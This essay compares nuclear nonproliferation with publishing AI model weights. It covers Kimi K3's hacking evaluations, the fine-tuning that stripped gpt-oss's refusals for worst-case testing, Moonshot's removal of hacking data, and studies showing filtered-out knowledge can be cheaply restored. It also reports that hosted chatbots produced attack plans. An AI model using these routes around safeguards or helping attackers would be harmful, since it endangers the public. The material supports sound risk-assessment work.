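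Iran's delegation told the IAEA's board in September that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities (Press TV's *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities* (2026)). In December Eslami said that Iran could rebuild using its own expertise. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* likewise says that the strikes, though they set the programme back, did not eliminate Iran's ability to build a bomb.

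Iran has an interest in discouraging further attacks, and the Arms Control Association, which considers the strikes illegal, favours negotiation. But before the bombing, US officials had also concluded that renewed limits would not take away what Iran's engineers had learned. Air strikes cannot remove that knowledge either, except by killing the engineers.

Iran has apparently not tested its claim. In late October Grossi said there was no sign that it had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Sky News Arabia's *غروسي* ("Grossi"). This is weak evidence that Iran has lost the ability, since its leaders may expect a rebuilt plant to be attacked again. Before the second war, US intelligence thought that Iran intended to recover what it could. A long halt would still erode some of Iran's expertise, because people lose practical skills when they stop using them, as MacKenzie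 and Spinardi argued about weapons designers. Each year without a working plant also leaves Iran with fewer places to train new engineers.

### A simulated race between hiding and detection

Allison and Herzog published their simulation three months after the first strikes. They ask whether AI and other technologies could help states hide a weapons programme faster than new instruments help others find it. They score the technologies that help proliferation at 20 and those that help detection at 50, reflecting the broad expert view that detection is now ahead. The proliferation score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, quickly at first and then more slowly. The detection score rises in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis.

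The gap between the scores determines the chance of detecting a secret programme, which never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume that a state somewhere in the world starts such a programme once every 20 years on average. They try three growth rates for the proliferators' technologies, with either two modest improvements in detection or three large early ones. They then repeat the simulation assuming that more states try once hiding becomes easy, which raises the rate of attempts up to fourfold.

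| Initial doubling time of proliferators' technologies | Modest detection upgrades | Large early upgrades | Modest upgrades, more states tempted | Large upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| About 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The percentages are the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. Most of them are determined by when the proliferators' score overtakes the detectors'. Detectors find about 98% of programmes when they lead by 10 points and about 12% when they trail by 10. In the slowest case with modest upgrades, proliferators take the lead after 6.3 years and keep it for the remaining 3.7. With 0.05 attempts a year and about 90% of them escaping detection, the expected number of undetected programmes is 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.17, which gives a 16% chance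 of at least one. In the fastest case, proliferators overtake after about 13 months. Large upgrades delay this only to about 17 months, so they hardly reduce the risk.

Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast, and acknowledge that it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics. The scores have no units, so the results depend heavily on where each one starts and stops. With a ceiling of 40 instead of 120, proliferators would never pull ahead, and the risk would stay below 1% however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog also report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the cases where AI improves fastest, but their equation gives a reduction of only about 6%.

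The seven-month doubling time describes growth in some AI abilities. Using it here assumes that concealing an enrichment plant gets easier at the same pace, although the plant still needs buildings, electricity and uranium. The model also assumes that detection can only improve, but in Iran it got much worse when inspectors lost access. The simulation is more convincing as an argument for improving detection early than as an estimate of risk.

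Allison and Herzog think that if AI improves very quickly, governments would have to rely more on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb and on controlling the technologies, including model weights. They want export-control agreements to cover open-weight models that someone could fine-tune for weapons work, though such a rule would come too late for models already published.

### Published weights leave nothing to inspect

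An agency that inspected published weights as the IAEA inspects nuclear material would have no initial inventory to check against, just as investigators had no total for Khan's design files. Download counts don't show how many copies exist, because a company might download the same file a thousand times for its servers and one person might share a single download with a thousand others. Sealing a computer would prevent anyone from using the copy on it, but the owner could have made another beforehand.

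Iran's missing uranium is a manageable problem compared with published model weights. If inspectors reach the tunnels, they can weigh the uranium there and subtract it from 440.9 kilograms to estimate how much is still missing. They can then watch Iran dilute what they found, after which making a bomb from it would again require a great deal of enrichment. Witnesses can also watch someone delete a copy of a model, but they can't know how many other copies remain.

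Published weights also have no equivalent of Iran's three enrichment plants, whose loss took away all its known working capacity. If an attacker destroyed every data centre in a country, people there could not use their largest models until they had hardware again, which could take a long time. But they would not have to train the models again, because they could restore them from a single copy on a portable drive or a server abroad. Inspectors can still check data centres and large stocks of chips, since these are physical.

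### Breakout time and release lag

Release lag is the time a comparable open-weight model takes to follow a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for hacking skills. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may be tempted to treat this lag as AI's breakout time, since both are intervals before something dangerous becomes possible.

Breakout time describes one actor's path, starting from that actor's own decision. Iran's breakout time was under a week in May 2025, but that brought no other country closer to breakout. Release lag describes how long a capability stays scarce. It passes without any decision by the people who will eventually misuse the model, and it ends for all of them on the same day. The nearest nuclear counterpart would be the time centrifuges took to go from a technology few countries had mastered to one most could build. By Kemp's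 account, that took until the end of the 1980s.

Confusing the release lag with the time a group needs before it can attack can make a threat look either too close or too distant. Suppose an open-weight model will match today's best closed model in six months. The release lag is then six months for every group, but the time to an attack varies. A criminal group that has everything else it needs might attack on the day of release. A group that must spend two years learning laboratory skills would still need 18 months after the release, even if it began today. A third group might get past the closed model's safeguards this week and not have to wait for the release.

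Governments can also do different things in the two intervals. During a breakout, they can pressure a particular state, bargain with it or bomb its plants. They usually don't know who the future attackers are during a release lag, so that time is most useful for general defences, such as repairing software. A limit on centrifuges or uranium can keep a state's breakout time long for as long as the state observes it. Delaying the release of an open-weight model by six months gives defenders six more months, and nobody can extend the delay once the model is published.

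## Kimi K3: who gained what when the weights were published

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only as a hosted model, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, two government bodies, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported how well the model could hack. Moonshot then published the weights. Because people could use K3 before they could keep a copy, we can separate what they gained at each step.

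K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. If each takes up four bits, the file is 1.4 terabytes. Ten data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, but with almost no memory left for the computation. Renting sixteen such chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a month, which a company can afford but most individuals cannot.

People without the hardware to run K3 can use it through a company that hosts it. Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify and pass on the model, though some businesses that sell access must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. Hosting companies take over part of the control that Moonshot gave up, but they cannot control an attacker who runs the model on private hardware, and such an attacker is unlikely to care about the licence.

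### What the British and American testers found

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model tries to write an exploit for each flaw, which is a program that takes advantage of it. The test awards credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target by running any code on it.

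K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which is made by the Chinese company Z.ai and was the best open-weight model for hacking in June. But K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. An expert might be able to finish a partial exploit by hand, but a novice would have little use for one.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which begin with looking for a way in, go on to stealing passwords and end with taking out data. The evaluators estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. They gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and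 require more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from finishing than 17 out of 32 suggests.

K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the most capable closed models. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even a 10% rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success.

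Real attacks would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way through that its designers had built in. The evaluators also gave the model its initial access. They concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it and supplies that access. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

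The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The comparison therefore shows which model is more capable, but not which would be more useful to a criminal with an ordinary account, who might get more help from K3 than from a more capable model that refuses.

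The finding about safeguards also limits how much publication could have added, because from 16 July anyone with an account could apparently already ask K3 for help with an attack. For an attacker with suitable hardware, publication added a private copy that Moonshot could neither monitor nor withdraw. Such a copy matters most for a long operation, or to someone who expects the police to look for records.

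### How long open models take to catch up

AISI measures release lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding a leading closed model that performed about as well as the open one, and counting the months between their releases. Its main set has 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task.

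On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag comes from these two results. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The range describes the leading open model, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even when it came out.

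The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may accept a lower success rate, but more attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

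AISI warns against using the narrower gap between open and closed models to predict the next one. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. No one could tell from the earlier lag how soon an open model would match them. K3's July results suggest that it had not yet matched them.

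Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has published a newer figure for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. This does not necessarily mean the gap widened after July, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch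 AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, so the lag had grown slightly by May 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest estimates. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to when the open model's weights were published. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind on publication. Its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December, was 64 days behind when it was published in November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on publication.

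The choice of test can matter more than any of these differences. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, which probably explains part of the difference.

| Source | What it measures | Release lag |
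|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days on publication |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days on publication |

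### Who is waiting for the weights

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a simple model in which each group finds a substitute at a steady rate, λ, per year. The chance that a group still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Because publication gives everyone the model at once, a group's expected gain at that point is:

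gain = usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At those rates, after one year, publication would give sophisticated attackers about 39% of the model's usefulness and defenders about 50%. Opportunistic attackers would gain nearly all of it because they have hardly any other route to it. Some defenders do use such models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not claim that publication is better overall.

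The model also assumes that opportunists start misusing the weights as soon as they are public. One version adds delays, but only for sophisticated attackers and defenders. This assumption probably overstates what opportunists gain at first from an AI model as large as K3, because they are the least able to pay for hardware.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) criticises developers for often not saying which attackers they have in mind, and proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The example below compares a state agency, a criminal group and a lone individual on these traits. Every number in it is invented. The example's model is as large as K3, but its hosted version has safeguards that work reasonably well.

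| Illustrative months needed | State agency | Criminal group | Lone individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get a comparable model without publication | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| To get hardware for the published weights | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| To prepare for the cyber task | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| To prepare for the physical task, without a model | 12 | 30 | 60 |

Without publication, an attacker might get past a hosted model's safeguards, steal a model or wait for another open one. Only the state agency can get a model quickly in these ways. After publication, each attacker uses either the published weights or one of these other routes, whichever is faster. Hardware takes the individual nine months because he cannot afford sixteen chips and has to wait for a smaller version of the model.

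The cyber task is to break into a weakly defended company and steal its files. To prepare, an attacker learns to direct the model and finds a first way in, and can do both while waiting for the model. The attack then takes one month. Without public weights, the criminal group waits six months for the model, which is longer than the two months it needs to prepare, so the task takes seven months in total. With public weights, it gets the model in one month but still needs two to prepare, so the task takes three.

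The physical task is a long laboratory project that takes 30 months of preparation without the model, then two months of final work. The criminal group starts preparing without the model, and getting it cuts the remaining preparation time by a fifth. Before publication, the group works unaided for 6 months and the model cuts the other 24 to 19.2, for a total of 27.2 months including the final work. After publication, the group works unaided for 1 month and the model cuts the other 29 to 23.2, for a total of 26.2.

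| Illustrative months to capability | State agency | Criminal group | Lone individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber task, before publication | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Cyber task, after publication | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Cyber task, once a small version exists | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical task, before publication | 11.8 | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| Physical task, after publication | 11.6 | 26.2 | 51.8 |
| Physical task, once a small version exists | 11.6 | 26.0 | 50.0 |

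The criminal group gains the most at publication, because the model was the main thing it lacked for the cyber attack. The state agency saves no time on the cyber task, because its own preparation takes as long as finding a substitute. The individual saves three months at first and eight once a small version exists. The biggest gain in the example therefore comes some time after publication, when few people may be paying attention.

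On the physical task, each attacker finishes sooner by only a fifth of the time gained in getting the model. The criminal group gets the model five months sooner but saves only one month out of more than two years. This small saving depends on the assumption that everyone would have found a comparable model within a year anyway. If the individual would never have found one, he would need 62 months without publication and 50 months with a small published version.

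A fifth may also be the wrong figure, since the 2025 laboratory trial with novices left the size of any benefit very uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a RAND paper in which Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that current models already increase the risk of biological weapons. It also cites a warning from CNAS that help with failed experiments could speed up the work of non-state groups. A long project probably loses most of its time to failed experiments, so a model that was good at diagnosing them could save much more than a fifth.

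The example measures time but not the chance of success or the number of people trying. Individuals who could download a model far outnumber gangs and intelligence agencies. If a small version lets a hundred thousand people attempt an attack, the few who succeed may do more harm in total than the groups that benefited first.

### Smaller models

The individual might wait more or less than nine months for a smaller model. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because people might use it for hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company also released a smaller version, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. At four bits per parameter, Flash takes up 160 gigabytes, about a ninth as much as K3. It would fit on two chips, which at the same assumed rent would cost about $4,300 a month, compared with $35,000 for K3.

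The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks that almost anyone with some savings can run Flash day and night, and that it needs hardly any human help to carry out attacks. The first claim fits the arithmetic. The second goes further than the test results for K3, because K3 usually stopped about halfway through an undefended network, though Flash is a different model and may do better.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the general performance of the best closed models within a year. If the same holds for hacking, an individual with a gaming computer gets a new hacking ability within about a year of its first appearance in a closed model. Defenders who judge their exposure by the first open-weight release would have prepared for gangs by then, but might not be ready for the much larger number of amateurs.

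### Tests, attacks and predictions

Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws. It wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let an attacker copy files from the user's computer.

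So an old model may remain dangerous even as people repair software, because attackers can learn from each published repair where to look, and anyone who updates late is exposed. But the researchers ran a controlled test and harmed nobody. Lambert (2026) adds in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal would still have to set up such a website and get people to visit it.

In August, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An open-source agent is a scaffold around a model that may itself be closed, so the finding does not establish that the attackers needed published weights.

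Lambert, who writes about open models and generally favours them, saw "little public evidence that much has changed" more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. He concluded that Claude Mythos would have caused more incidents if its weights had leaked in April, but no catastrophe. Researchers then disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert largely kept his view but admitted he was nervous about it. More disclosures do not necessarily mean more attacks, since defenders are also using models to look for flaws.

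The public record probably understates misuse of open models in particular. When a gang runs its own copy, no hosting company has logs to report, so investigators would usually have to find the model on a seized computer or recognise its output in the attack. A low number of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one, though a large wave of destructive attacks would be hard to miss whichever model the attackers used.

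Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that they had started using AI years ago. Their accounts do not show that open weights were essential. In November the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. If hosted models already give this kind of advice, publishing another model's weights adds less to the risk.

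An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, argues that many feared terrorist uses of new technology remain hypothetical because terrorist groups prefer cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects AI's effects on terrorism to grow gradually, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. The preference for cheap tools is only partly reassuring, because a small open model is free to download and easy to adapt. It also suggests that terrorists will first use models for familiar work such as translating, writing and planning.

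Two studies from late 2026 look ahead to more serious attacks. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that the risk from malicious non-state groups is growing and that policy has not kept up with the technology. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It treats such an attack as credible but yet to happen, and sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Such predictions are especially useful for open models because nobody can observe someone preparing an attack with a private copy, though the attack itself can reveal how the copy was used.

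## gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro: reducing danger before release

A developer with the only copy of a model can test it, retrain it, delay its release or keep it on its own servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control that version, so it has to anticipate misuse instead of reacting to it. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to anticipate misuse of its open-weight model gpt-oss by finding out how dangerous it could make the model. In October 2026 Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

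### One decision for every recipient

Governments also review nuclear exports in advance, but each decision covers one sale to a known buyer. When a company applies to export a reactor part, officials can ask what the part is for, demand inspections or refuse. If the buyer later breaks its promises, they can stop the next shipment. Nobody has to apply for a copy of a published model, and there is no next shipment to stop. A reviewer therefore has to judge the model by what the most capable hostile recipient could do with it.

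Nuclear suppliers can also change the product. Many research reactors originally ran on highly enriched uranium, which a thief could use in a bomb. Since the late 1970s the United States has helped operators switch to fuel enriched to less than 20%, because a bomb made from it would be impractically large. A thief without an enrichment plant can do little with this fuel, but a state with centrifuges could enrich it further, and most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb would already be done.

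Removing dangerous knowledge from a model similarly holds back people who cannot train it further, but still gives those who can a nearly finished product. The model is worse than the fuel in one respect, because a state has to enrich every batch of fuel separately, while one person who restores a model's missing ability can share the result with everyone.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

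Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that refusal rates describe only the released model, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that hardly ever refused, and trained copies to be as good as possible at biology or hacking. OpenAI kept these copies private.

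The hypothetical attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The published weights give such an attacker the expensive part.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions for the tests to answer. The first was whether the altered model would reach "High" capability, a fixed threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, that means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological ability of open models, which depends on what other companies have already published.

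For the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent use by an attacker who had got past its safeguards. For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the altered model could do

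OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. One was new and used 52 laboratory procedures that specialists had carried out and that nobody could look up online. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and did worse on the other three. On other tests run with SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The altered gpt-oss fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

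OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss usually scored higher than the other open models, but it had a clear lead only on the new test. On SecureBio's tests it scored three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. The comparison overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, because the rivals did not get the same extra training. When neither had web access, at least one open rival scored about as well on most of the biology tests as gpt-oss did before OpenAI altered it.

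The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 practice puzzles from hacking competitions, then tested it on professional-level ones. It improved by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3. Neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but someone would probably notice them on a live system.

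The unaltered gpt-oss had never refused a task in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. These causes were less reassuring than the scores, because every developer was already trying to fix them for commercial reasons, and a model that learns to persist with long programming jobs will do the same with long attacks.

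OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues expected the release to add only slightly to the biological ability that was already public. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because a company with some of the best training methods in the world was trying to make its own model look dangerous. But it shows only how far OpenAI got with limited training data and simple tools, and the researchers accept that restoring the documents they had filtered out might have produced a more capable model. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that the available tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

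A developer therefore needs a margin between the worst result it measures and the level it considers unacceptable, to allow for what attackers will discover after publication. In biology that margin may have been narrow. The altered gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3, and a month earlier OpenAI had released a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High.

### When small increases add up

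OpenAI's second question reflects an argument that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made in 2024. As Commey summarises it, the risk of an open model has to be measured against its substitutes. If an attacker can already get the same help from a web search or another model, publication adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues also trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to the same two features: people can customise them, and nobody can monitor them well. A ban would therefore also take benefits away from legitimate users, which is hard to justify if it prevents almost no harm.

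The argument makes sense for a single release, but each release then becomes one of the substitutes for the next. Suppose a reviewer approves any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best one already public. After 15 such releases, the best public model could be twice as capable. Wallace and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, warning that a series of open releases could reach high or critical levels of risk without any obvious jump. They say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

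Hacking ability has already risen a long way like this. In August 2025, gpt-oss failed on every simulated network unless it had hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The networks were different, so the results do not measure how much hacking ability rose. Several companies had published better models in between, and each could have pointed to a competitor's model that was nearly as good.

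Defenders of open release can reply that withholding one model changes little when equivalents exist. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may decide a model is too dangerous to publish, only for another to publish a similar one with minimal evaluation. According to The Next Web, the non-profit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, and Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model. If a more cautious company withheld an equivalent model, its legitimate users would go without it, while attackers could use GLM-5.2.

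This reply is convincing when an equivalent is already public. It is weaker when people only expect one, because a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. It is also weaker when the equivalent is a hosted model with good safeguards, since some attackers will not get past them. It can also be hard to tell whether two models are equivalent. Zhang notes that estimates of marginal risk require a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. OpenAI's comparison had this problem because only one of the models received the extra training.

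If every developer relies on the reply, none of them will refuse. The reply shows that one company cannot stop the series alone, but it does not make the total risk acceptable. Stopping the series would take a fixed limit that applied to every developer capable of reaching it. OpenAI's High threshold is fixed, but it applies only to OpenAI.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). At first the model was available only through Moonshot. Moonshot released the weights in early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

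The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learns by trial and error. The company wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without harming its general programming ability. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the upper limit of hacking ability. It may also have had a legal motive, since a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict tools that find software flaws automatically.

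On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. Its predecessor scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore reduced the increase from one model to the next from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

How much this matters to an attacker depends on the attack. The table below treats each score as the chance of success on any one task and assumes that results are independent across tasks and attempts.

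| Version | One task, one attempt | One task, two attempts | Five tasks in a row, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% | 55% | 0.4% |
| K3.1 Pro with the removal | 81% | 96% | 35% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 99% | 61% |

The removal makes a considerable difference to an attack in which five things must all work the first time, but very little if the attacker can try again. In practice, a model may fail on the same kind of flaw every time. Trying again would then not help, and the removal would matter more than the middle column suggests.

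The remaining 81% suggests that a model can learn to hack without much material about hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to attack it or fix it, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model good at programming. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software. If so, the removal must have reduced that benefit too.

The base model may be another reason. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base still contained whatever K3 had originally learned about hacking, and the removal could affect only what Moonshot added afterwards.

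The 81% also describes the model as Moonshot trained it, whereas OpenAI's method would measure how well it could hack after hostile training. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what someone might achieve by replacing the missing material, though they would need suitable data and a lot of hardware for a model this large.

Moonshot's stated aim is also a relative standard, despite the word "absolute". If the limit is the best hacking ability of any model, including closed ones, a company can publish any model slightly behind the best closed one. Someone who already had access to the best closed model gained little from the release. But for someone whose alternative was Kimi K3, the release raised the score available to them on Moonshot's test from 33% to 81%.

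### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Researchers have tried a more thorough version of Moonshot's approach, filtering the data before the model's first training. Refusal training and attempts to make a finished model forget something seem to leave much of the underlying knowledge in place, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. A model that was never trained on the material has to learn it from scratch.

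In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist word list, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a second program to keep some harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

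The researchers tested the models with harmless questions about related biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the other defences withstood. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main alternative defence.

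This is still little protection in absolute terms, since 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filtering would now cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not the main obstacle and think good data would be harder for an attacker to get. They used an existing collection of 24,453 documents, whose makers had reported spending more than $200,000 on the data and accompanying tests. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect and would take more expertise.

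That argument is reasonable when the knowledge is secret or scattered, but it fails when the missing data are easy to download. Maiwald and colleagues tested such a case with protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viral proteins but hardly affected their other predictions. However, the viral sequences came from a public database, and further training on them restored nearly all the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79.

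Two other groups used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, to lose less of the surrounding text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing.

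The researchers also found that, to reach the level of an unfiltered model, the filtered model needed 13 times as much further training as one that had learned the medical material and then been made to forget it. The figure of 7,000 therefore does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much effort. The training figure is probably much smaller because the filtered model had already learned language and related science, and only had to add the medicine.

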